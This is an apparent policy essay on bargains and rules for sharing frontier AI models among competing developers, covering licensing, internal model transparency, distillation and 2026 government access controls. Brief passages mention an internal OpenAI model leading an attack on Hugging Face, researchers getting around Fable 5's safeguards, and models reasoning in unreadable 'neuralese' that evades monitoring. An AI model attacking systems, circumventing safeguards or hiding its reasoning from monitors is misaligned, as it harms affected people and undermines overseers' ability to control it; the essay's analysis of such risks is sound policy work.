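In the model, a laggard gains knowledge only from its own research or as a gift. A real trailing company can also buy access to the leader's public model, train on its answers or hire its staff. These options make the leader's offer less valuable and weaken its threat to stop sharing. They may also make the leader more willing to deal, since a laggard that can become competitive again by copying or hiring remains dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint between countries, includes this kind of leakage by letting some of the leading country's knowledge reach the follower without any agreement.

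A company that falls behind in models may be ahead in something else. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, OpenAI told investors that its early spending on computing capacity gave it a key advantage, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). A developer in that position has little reason to accept a bargain that would keep it in second place permanently.

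Competition would also make sharing less rewarding. In the model, the two players split the full benefit of shared knowledge. But if two companies sell equally good products, they may cut their prices, which passes much of the benefit to customers. Suppose a shared unit gives each company a benefit of 0.2 instead of the example's 0.45. The leader's temptation to withhold it then rises from 0.45 to 0.7 a period, while the laggard gains less from cooperating.

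The model also assumes that the leader makes discoveries at the same rate however much it knows, whereas real developers use their best AI models to speed up research. A laggard that stayed two units behind would then take longer to catch up as the leader's models improved. Sharing one old discovery for each new one might therefore fail to preserve the laggard's threat, and preserving that threat is the main advantage of sharing over payment.

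A laggard that really stopped racing would lose its threat in another way. Its researchers would probably leave for companies still building frontier models, and investors would value it as a business that sells other people's technology. After two years it might have all the knowledge the leader had shared but few people who could use it to restart the race. The bargain would last longer if it let the laggard keep a research team on permitted work. Stafford and Trager accept that a real agreement might allow research in related areas, provided it didn't come too close to TAI.

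Finally, a deal between two companies wouldn't restrain their other competitors. If Anthropic shared its methods with OpenAI in return for restraint, Google would still be close behind, and Anthropic would have given up its methods but still be unable to slow down without risking its lead. The nuclear treaty addressed this problem by binding many countries at once. A similar agreement among AI developers would have to include at least the few leading ones, and a promise among competitors not to do research would also raise antitrust questions.

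The public might not want such a deal even if the companies did. Stafford and Trager measure only the players' own gains and losses. They note that the most dangerous technologies might warrant a complete ban, and that with others the public might lose more from slower progress than it gained from fewer accidents.

### Licensing that makes a rival's research unprofitable

Economists have studied a version of this bargain in which the rival doesn't have to promise restraint. Arora and Fosfuri (1999) observe in *Licensing the Market for Technology* that established firms in technology industries often license their technology to potential competitors. Gallini (1984) showed in *Deterrence by market sharing* that a firm may do this strategically, so that the rival has less to gain from developing its own technology, which might turn out to be better.

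Suppose a rival can spend $100 million on research that has an even chance of success, and success would earn it $260 million. After subtracting the cost of the research, the rival would gain $30 million on average. The established firm would earn $400 million if the research failed and $100 million if it succeeded, for an average of $250 million.

Now suppose the leader offers a licence that leaves the rival with $70 million and the leader with $300 million. Both are better off. The rival also has no reason to take the licence and do the research anyway, because success would now add only $190 million to what it already earns. An even chance of that is worth $95 million, which is less than the $100 million cost.

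The licence restrains the rival by changing its incentives, so neither side has to monitor secret research. Licensing also eliminates inefficient research spending, according to *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* (Gallini and Winter, 1985). But the paper also found that the possibility of licensing can encourage research in a market with two firms, depending on where the firms start. A leader therefore can't assume that a rival with a licence will do less research.

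The method works better on some AI companies than others. A firm that mainly wants a good coding product may decide not to train its own model if it can license an excellent one cheaply. A firm that hopes to reach TAI expects a far larger return from its own research. If success in the example were worth $2 billion, a 50% chance of success would add an expected $965 million to the rival's licence income, and no plausible discount would make the research unprofitable. SpaceX, for instance, sells other developers' models in Grok Build while it continues to build Grok.

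Rivals would also need to trust that the licence would last. The Windsurf and Cursor disputes showed that a supplier may try to withdraw access when a competitor buys the customer, or seems about to. A company that stops research because it can rent a better model could be left without a competitive model if the supplier changes its mind. A leader that wanted to discourage a rival's research would therefore have to offer long contracts that it couldn't easily cancel.

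### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI, a leading developer, publicly promised restraint in its charter, published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). If a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger for this commitment.

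OpenAI said it made the promise because a competitive race late in the development of AGI might leave too little time for safety. The promise goes further than what the laggard agrees to in Stafford and Trager's bargain, because OpenAI would help the leader as well as stop racing. It doesn't require the leader to give anything in return, though OpenAI said it would settle the details in case-by-case agreements. It also lets OpenAI judge whether the other project is safe enough and close enough to success, and includes no penalty if OpenAI keeps competing.

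The clause's present status is unclear. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI on 26 April and omitted the promise. In the nearest passage, he expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until serious problems have been sufficiently solved, but he does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

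In June, OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that these five principles guide its work. But the charter was still on its website in August with the clause intact, and Altman's document doesn't say it replaces the charter. So the promise seems to be formally still in force, but OpenAI's newer statements give little reason to rely on it. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, yet his document doesn't explain why it leaves the clause out.

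OpenAI has more recently favoured limits that would apply while developers continue to compete. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. They also wrote that competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power, which is an argument against any deal that would leave one developer alone at the frontier.

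## The case for giving rivals the leader's internal models

A technology-sharing bargain needs the leader's consent, but a law could require developers to share their best models with one another while they continue to compete. A 2026 proposal calls this internal model transparency. Once a developer deploys a model for its own staff, it would also have to serve that model to researchers at other developers. The rivals could run the model but wouldn't receive its weights, training methods or data.

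The proposal leaves several of its terms unsettled:

| Question | What the proposal requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who must share? | Developers on an agreed list | Who is on the list, and who decides |
| Which models? | Any model deployed for internal use | How to stop a developer serving a weakened copy |
| Who gets access? | Researchers at other developers, and possibly trusted investigators such as METR | Who counts as a researcher |
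| When? | Once internal deployment begins | What counts as deployment |
| At what price? | No set price | How to stop a developer charging so much that rivals can't afford real use |
| How would anyone check? | Compare what a developer's own researchers can use with what it serves to others | How to find a model that a developer hides |

The rule could start as American law, since the closest competitors are American. The author accepts that the United States would then give up some of its lead over China, and suggests applying the rule in both countries if that loss is too great. Inspectors would have less to check than under a limit on computing power, but the author doubts that the US government yet has the technical capacity to police internal models.

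### Why sharing might calm the race

The argument has four steps:

1. A developer that alone can use a better model does research faster than its rivals.
2. Developers race to automate AI research because they want that advantage, or fear that a rival will get it.
3. If every developer could use the model, the advantage would disappear.
4. Developers would then spend less on automating AI research and compete in other ways.

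Suppose Google has the best model for scientific research and Anthropic has the best one for coding. Today Anthropic can use its coding model to build a better science model and overtake Google. Under the rule, Google's researchers could use the same coding model, and Google might win because it has better scientific data. Google would also have avoided the cost of building a top coding model. If every developer reasons this way, they all invest less in coding models and more in things the rule doesn't share, such as data.

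But once Google's staff used the new science model, Google would have to serve it to Anthropic too. Anthropic could then train on the model's answers and recover some of what the model had learned from Google's data. Data is therefore a safe advantage only if the rule also bans this kind of training, called distillation.

There is good evidence for the first step. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses METR's data to compare Anthropic's best internal model with its best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate for Epoch's own index, Anthropic's staff were about 1.5 times as productive as they would have been with the public model.

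In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between companies' internal and public models to grow. He points out that a public release takes classifiers, product design, legal work and extra training for tasks like making slides. None of that speeds up a company's own research, so a company trying to win the race has less and less reason to release its models.

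The second step is harder to establish. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* supports it by arguing that if the state that loses an AI race can soon steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less frightening, so both states have less reason to hurry. Legal access for rivals should have a similar effect.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* applies the same reasoning to a much more drastic policy. Under a US–China agreement, developers would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments at once, while keeping weights secret. Developers might then stop working on "neuralese", in which a model reasons in a form that people can't read. At present each company has a reason to try it in case a rival does so first. If research were public, a company that adopted neuralese would make its models harder to monitor, and its competitors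 would immediately share any advantage it gained.

Internal model transparency would remove less of the incentive to race, because a developer could still keep its methods secret. Good coding models also earn a lot of money, as the proposal's author concedes, so companies would keep racing to build them even if the research advantage vanished.

The third step holds only if rivals could make equal use of the model, and a rival short of chips couldn't. Secrecy is also a problem. To get the full benefit, Google's engineers would have to share their code, results and plans with an Anthropic model running on servers Anthropic controls. Many companies would withhold their most important work, which is where help would matter most.

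### Who would still pay to build the best model

*Parker Whitfill's quick takes* describes a scenario in which OpenAI trains GPT-6, uses it to build GPT-7, and uses that to build GPT-8. A fast follower then uses GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and takes the lead without having paid for GPT-7 or GPT-8. Today OpenAI could try to prevent this by refusing access to GPT-8, but the rule would require OpenAI to grant it.

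Whether OpenAI would still build GPT-8 depends on how much it expects to earn from customers. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to build, and the developer expects $1.5 billion in profit from customers and $1 billion from its lead in research, so it goes ahead. If the rule removes the research benefit, the model would lose $500 million, and the developer waits until training is cheaper. But if the expected profit from customers is $2.5 billion, the developer builds the model on the same schedule with or without the rule. The rule slows only projects that would lose money without the research advantage.

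The outcome also depends on the price of access. If rivals pay only the running costs, they contribute nothing to the $2 billion. If they pay more than $500 million above those costs, the first project is profitable again, and the developer has a new reason to hurry because it can sell research help to its competitors. A regulator would therefore keep the price low to slow the race, or let it rise to keep someone building better models.

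### Secret use before official deployment

A developer could try to evade the rule by calling a model experimental, so that its use didn't count as deployment, while a small team used it for research for months. If the developer left the model idle, others would have little to complain about, because its own research would slow down.

The definition of internal deployment therefore matters. METR's chart, which Brinton used, dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. A rule based on that date would not cover a model that only 50 researchers could use. Companies can already separate partial from full deployment. The Straits Times reported, for example, that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

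Secrecy within companies may also increase. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, expects that only a few teams, senior managers and security staff will know what the most advanced systems can do. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, also expects these systems to do more of the research themselves, so a company would need to share the secret with fewer people.

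Patel proposes a trigger that is harder to avoid. A developer could use a model to build its successor only after the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. The developer could take as long as it liked to prepare the release. Brinton would similarly let developers use only publicly released models in their own research, though he doesn't think this would slow progress enough on its own.

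These rules would make the model public but might not give rivals the research help they want. Patel suggests that released models could refuse to help with frontier machine-learning research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use them for it during the 90 days. The public version would refuse American rivals too. Internal model transparency would work only if rivals got the version that the developer's own researchers use.

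Patel also argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is too dangerous to use for building its successor. He thinks that if a company's monitors can't catch a user making a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch rogue AI agents in its own data centre. The two risks overlap less than he suggests. A model can behave well by itself and still help someone who tricks it, and the public includes far more people who would try than a vetted research staff does. Researchers at rival companies would be a much smaller group than the public, and easier to identify.

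Any version would need evidence from inside the companies. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its delayed training run or will see the day the run begins. Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence for the delay. A framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Inspectors could compare these disclosures with computer logs and staff accounts.

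### Copying what the leader serves

Internal model transparency has no rule on distillation. A rival could send millions of prompts to an unreleased model and train on the answers, perhaps months before ordinary customers could use it.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay suggested that wider access would speed up competitors, for example through distillation. Access could also show them which research directions work and help them attract investment. One safeguard suggested in the discussion was to limit how much each researcher can use the model and have people, with AI help, check about 0.1% of the conversations.

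Detecting distillation would be harder at a large rival than among scattered academics. If 2,000 engineers each had 200 exchanges a day with the model, they would produce 36 million in 90 days. Anthropic accused Moonshot of just over 23 million exchanges from May to July 2026. Auditors therefore couldn't tell a busy research department from a distillation campaign by volume alone. They would have to look at what people asked and what happened to the answers, and a 0.1% sample would give them 36,000 exchanges to read.

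Limits designed to protect model weights wouldn't solve this either. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would cap the data leaving research data centres at about 1 megabyte a second, partly to stop anyone smuggling out a model. At four bytes per token, that cap would still let out about 20 billion tokens of text a day.

### Would every developer move faster?

The rule would probably speed up AI progress overall in the short term, as the proposal's author expects, because it would let trailing companies back into the race. Having more companies in the race would also make a later slowdown harder to negotiate, because more of them would have to agree.

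The leader could also speed up, because a rival that used the shared model to build a better one would have to give the leader access to the new model. Any developer's breakthrough in automating research would help all the others within days, so progress would slow only if the fall in investment outweighed the gain from sharing.

Another commenter on Kokotajlo's essay suggested that sharing might reduce investment by making secret methods less valuable, but was unsure how much to trust this argument. The commenter also preferred that knowledge flow from reckless companies to careful ones, not the reverse. Internal model transparency gives every developer on the list the same access, so it can't limit sharing to that direction.

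Developers may also wait for one another to stop. In a game-theoretic model described in Import AI (2026), better detection can at first discourage companies from stopping early, because each prefers to confirm that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

### A narrower proposal for outside safety researchers

Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* avoids many of these problems by leaving competitors out. Its goal is "model access parity", meaning only a small gap between the models available to a frontier company's staff and those available to outsiders. These outsiders include safety researchers, auditors, academics, grantmakers and people working on defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. Nardo thinks parity might be worth more than a tenfold increase in these organisations' staff.

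Nardo sets trailing developers aside because their access raises "thorny issues" that don't arise with third parties, and because they gain less from it, since they presumably have their own models. Nardo doesn't list the issues and admits to not having thought much about them. Distillation and a faster race are obvious candidates.

For the companies furthest behind, their own models would be a poor substitute, as Nardo's table of lags implies.

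Nardo also lists five sources of unequal access, from most to least serious:

- the company never releases the model
- it releases the model late
- it adds safeguards that don't bind its own staff
- it charges too much or limits usage
- it doesn't let outsiders fine-tune the model or adapt it in other ways

Internal model transparency clearly addresses the first two. A developer could formally comply and still use the other three to keep rivals at a disadvantage. Nardo suggests selling access to outsiders without a markup, and expects that philanthropists could cover the cost, which might reach billions of dollars. A competing developer could usually pay for its own access.

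Security is another obstacle. Senior employees at frontier companies told Nardo that outside groups could best improve their chances of getting access by strengthening their security. Nardo doubts that this would be enough, because the companies' requirements keep changing. A commenter on the post was more hopeful, predicting that as companies rely less on trusting their own employees, they will build interfaces that are safe even if a user is hostile. The same interfaces would make it easier to serve outsiders, and probably rivals too.

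Denying competitors access to internal models harms safety. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR employee, argues that researchers at competing companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to expose bad practice. For example, the OpenAI model that led the attack on Hugging Face was used only internally, so safety teams at other developers could not test it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* cautions that companies may gladly report a competitor's recklessness but still share an interest in avoiding rules that would bind the whole industry.

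### Concentration of power

Internal model transparency could also prevent one company from controlling the most powerful AI. If rivals can use each model the leader builds, the leader will find it hard to pull far ahead of all of them.

In Kokotajlo's scenario without outside access, a few dozen people at a company and some government officials decide whether a system at least as good as the best human experts is safe. They might wrongly conclude that it shares their goals and let it build more powerful systems. If it does share their goals, they control an obedient system that could help them take over a government. Kokotajlo thinks even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse that position.

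He wants companies to give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in internal use. The researchers would look for flaws and do alignment research. He does not ask that rivals be allowed to use the models for their own development.

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, so secrecy achieves less than he had thought. Access therefore looks less dangerous, but internal model transparency also looks less useful, because developers already racing that hard may not slow down when they get a better model.

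One commenter objected that outside access wouldn't spread power, because whoever decides what goals a superintelligent system pursues would hold the power, however many people could use the system. That is a strong objection to relying on academic access, but it applies less to competing developers. They have the chips and staff to build their own systems, with goals the leader doesn't choose.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that in a crisis, the company hosting a model or that company's government can change what the model does, whatever ordinary customers have paid for. The leader could cut off rivals in the same way. The models they had already built with the leader's help would then limit its power.

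Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist, is more worried about who makes these decisions. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he warns of a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need approval from a few companies to do advanced work. His main example is Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research in Claude Fable 5. "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make," he writes.

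Konwinski's remedy is a public research commons with large amounts of computing power, access to leading models, and money from governments and philanthropists. He accepts that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest companies. Internal model transparency would do little for the universities he has in mind. If the law covered five developers, five companies would have access to the frontier instead of one, and everyone else would still need their permission.

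### What a workable rule would specify

The proposals contain many of the parts that a practical rule would need, although several of them were designed for other purposes:

| Part | How it could work | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The rule applies when staff or AI agents first use a model to help build later ones | Adapted from Patel, who would require public release first |
| Fixed delay | After registering a model, its builder waits 60 days, then everyone may use it for research on the same day | Waiting period from Amodei; the shared start date is an addition |
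| Metered use | Rivals pay running costs, up to a cap tied to the builder's own use | No-markup price from Nardo, for safety researchers; the cap is an addition |
| Logging | The operator records use and auditors check a sample | *AI 2040 transparency plan* and comments on Kokotajlo |
| No training on outputs | A rival that distils the model loses access and pays a penalty | Ban from developers' existing terms; the penalty is an addition |
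| Independent operator | A separate body runs the service, so the builder can't read rivals' prompts | An addition |

The delay would slow research less than its length suggests. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added a waiting period to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Making developers wait 60 days before using each new model in research postponed superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. Developers lose little because they keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The operator could use the delay to test the new model and prepare access for rivals.

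The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a similar arrangement. Developers would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule after independent risk tests, and in return they would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. A comparable exchange might make leaders less hostile to serving rivals, though an internal model is worth much more to them than the models they would publish under that plan.

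The operator would also have to check that rivals got the real model. It could run the same tasks on the builder's internal system and the rivals' service and compare the results. If the internal model succeeded on 60% of tasks and the rivals' version on 55%, the operator would need about 1,500 tasks on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The tasks would have to include research on frontier models, because a builder could weaken the answers on that subject alone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

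Developers would probably distrust the operator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were already worried that outside evaluators might carry secrets to their rivals. One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An operator serving every developer couldn't follow that rule itself, but it could assign separate staff to each company. It would also need either a copy of each developer's weights, which would create another target for thieves, or secure servers inside the developer's own data centre that the developer couldn't read.

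## Access for selected organisations, and the role of governments

A leader can also release a model only to organisations it thinks have a special need for it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and several of the organisations it admitted were competing developers. From June, the US government also influenced these decisions, first by blocking access to two of Anthropic's models and then by asking OpenAI to limit a launch.

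### What Project Glasswing offered

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic held it back because of its skill at hacking. It could find security flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. For example, it found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it. A company that maintains software can use the same skill to fix flaws before attackers find them.

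Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April to give such companies a head start. The named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that it did not name. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

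Partners ran the model through Anthropic's service or a cloud provider's, so they didn't receive the weights. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and simulate attacks to test their systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times the price of Fable 5.2. Anthropic also expected partners to share what they learned with one another as far as they could.

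### How the list grew

Anthropic first picked organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it gave a more precise criterion, that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that new partners also had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic then widened access in several steps.

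| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 19 May | IBM announced that it had joined |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications providers |
| August | More defenders, through security companies' products and a larger verification programme |
| 6 October | Any organisation or individual that qualified for one of three new tiers |

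The June group reportedly included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In August Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source developers, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported.

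Anthropic had a reason to move quickly, because in June it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and thought some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

### The competitors that Anthropic admitted

Google, whose Gemini models are among Claude's closest rivals, was the most important competitor on the list. CX Today reported that Microsoft has launched its MAI family of reasoning and coding models to compete more directly with Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and IBM also train their own models. OpenAI, Meta and xAI were not among the named partners.

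Anthropic admitted Google to Glasswing as a maker of software that billions of people use. A flaw in Google's Chrome browser endangers people who have never used Gemini, including Anthropic's own customers, so refusing Google would have hurt many people besides a competitor. Glasswing covered defensive work, so Google's engineers could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in Chrome, but using it to design the next Gemini training run would have been outside the terms.

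Anthropic also had commercial reasons to include these companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it but also sell Claude through their cloud services. Glasswing suggests that a leader will give a rival access for a narrow purpose when excluding it would harm others and the two companies already depend on each other. It is weak evidence that a leader would let the same rival use its best model for AI research.

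A smaller AI developer would have struggled to qualify. Theft of its model weights might be very dangerous, but Anthropic's test was about software that many other organisations depend on, and a young company may not have produced any.

### What early access did for the partners' software

The most detailed evidence on Glasswing's effects comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), by an economist at Queen Mary University of London. Mosk counted publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. He compared 13 Glasswing firms (the named partners, Anthropic itself and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which were ineligible to join throughout because of Anthropic's regional ban.

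Mosk used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. If N is the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in a firm's products in one month, his equation is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access.

The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between companies, and the month effect for anything that changed everyone's disclosures in a given month. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose than the Chinese firms'. Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. The Glasswing firms had averaged 29 disclosures a month each, so the rise is about 36 more per firm each month.

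More disclosures are usually good news, because a company normally publishes a flaw together with its fix. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times, and flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. Suppliers took no longer than before to fix the flaws that outsiders reported.

Mosk found no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers. The share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4%. But the number exploited did not change, so the lower share doesn't mean there were fewer successful attacks.

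The Chinese firms are a useful comparison because they never had access, but they are much smaller than the Glasswing firms, follow China's stricter disclosure rules, and use Chinese AI models that were weaker at finding flaws. When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms instead, the estimate fell to 0.339, which is equivalent to a rise of about 40%. This result was only marginally significant in one of his two statistical tests.

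Part of that drop probably comes from the shorter period. Mosk ended this comparison in May, before the June expansion could give the other firms access. The effect against the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. Some of the 26 firms may have been among the organisations that Anthropic admitted in April without naming, which would make the estimate too low.

The larger estimate may overstate Mythos Preview's effect, because by the summer Glasswing firms could also use other new American models that Chinese firms couldn't. Anthropic also chose the firms, and Mosk could count only the flaws they disclosed. Partners told Anthropic that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, far more than the roughly 470 extra disclosures a month that Mosk's estimate implies. He also couldn't see whether users installed the fixes. The results concern security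 and don't show whether access helped Google or Microsoft build better AI models.

### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He used export controls, which usually restrict what American companies send abroad, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

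The US government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's statement, as summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon was a Glasswing partner and also developed its own models. That alone is not evidence of a commercial motive, since Amazon also sells Claude and would lose business if the models were unavailable.

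Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

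The government relaxed the order in stages. In late June it let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reported that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while Anthropic worked with the government on wider access.

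The episode matters to trailing developers because a contract with the leader no longer guaranteed access. A foreign developer such as Mistral could not have used Fable 5 even if Anthropic had wanted it as a customer. If Anthropic had found a way to serve only Americans, an American rival would have had to keep its foreign engineers away from the model.

### Government approval of customers

The administration had already begun setting up a gentler process. In an executive order signed on 2 June, President Trump told federal agencies to design a framework for early government access to powerful models. Developers could volunteer to provide a model up to 30 days before its broader release, according to Fortune (2026).

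OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework was. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of customers, according to Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*. A source told Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, that OpenAI and the administration considered the model about equal to Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the request and launched a preview to around 20 partners on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

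It is less clear how much control the government had over the list. Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo that The Information obtained. In public, OpenAI said only that it had shared the participants' names with the government. The company argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, companies and defenders who need them.

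Uncertainty about who was in charge added to the problem. The White House had made the request to OpenAI, while the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, told Gold that the approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless", although he thought the government could legitimately recall a dangerous model.

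In July CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models. Its two sources said that Anthropic needed government approval for its partners in Glasswing, and OpenAI for its partners in Daybreak, a similar programme (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. They said that participation in government testing was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models (Income Magazine, *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*).

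Both accounts may be partly true. A company can legally refuse a voluntary request and still feel it has little choice, especially a month after the government shut off a competitor's two newest models. The White House had also just launched Gold Eagle, a programme to work with private companies on finding and fixing security flaws, and one of CNBC's sources expected officials to use it to coordinate access.

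### The review framework that few developers saw

The administration finished the framework from Trump's June order by 1 August and showed it to a selected group of technology companies that month. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from those discussions. In early September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led the appeal.

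They argued that secrecy strengthens the largest companies. A developer that has read the framework can prepare its tests and paperwork months before a launch, while one that hasn't may not learn of a problem until its model is ready. Models have typically held first place on Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so an unexpected 30-day review could take up more than half of a new leader's time at the top.

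The government may have good reasons to keep some details secret. If developers knew the exact tests, they could train a model to pass them without making it safer, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worry American officials. But these reasons don't explain why some competing companies could read the framework and others couldn't. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the deadlines, the types of model covered and how to challenge a decision.

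*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, contrasts Trump's order with the EU's AI Act. Both provide for government access to models, but the EU's powers come from a published law, while the American order uses a classified threshold to determine which models qualify. RUSI also warns that companies may privately accept terms they would oppose as an industry, because being a trusted partner of the American government can be commercially valuable.

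### Access at the end of 2026

Since October Anthropic has run this kind of access through a larger Cyber Verification Program. As of early December it covers Mythos 5.2 and several other models, and has three tiers:

| Tier | Main work allowed | Who can apply | Usual user limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None | Two days |
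| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. The government has therefore remained involved in access decisions after the summer's emergency, at least for the most sensitive uses.

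Competing developers can apply on the same terms, but they would get little help with AI research. The programme relaxes only the safeguards on cybersecurity, so any limits on building frontier models, like those in Fable 5, stay in place. Anthropic normally keeps records of use to check for abuse, so a competitor might have to leave details of its own unfixed flaws with Anthropic unless it qualified for an exemption. Competitors also could not let their customers send prompts to the model through their own products.

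Selecting organisations by need has an advantage over a general release because it gives a dangerous tool to the people who can do the most good with it. Mosk's results suggest that this worked for the first partners. Selection by need also tends to favour large companies, since they usually make the software that most people depend on, so a list of famous names doesn't prove favouritism. Anthropic's inclusion of the Linux Foundation, and later of water and power companies, is better evidence that need mattered.

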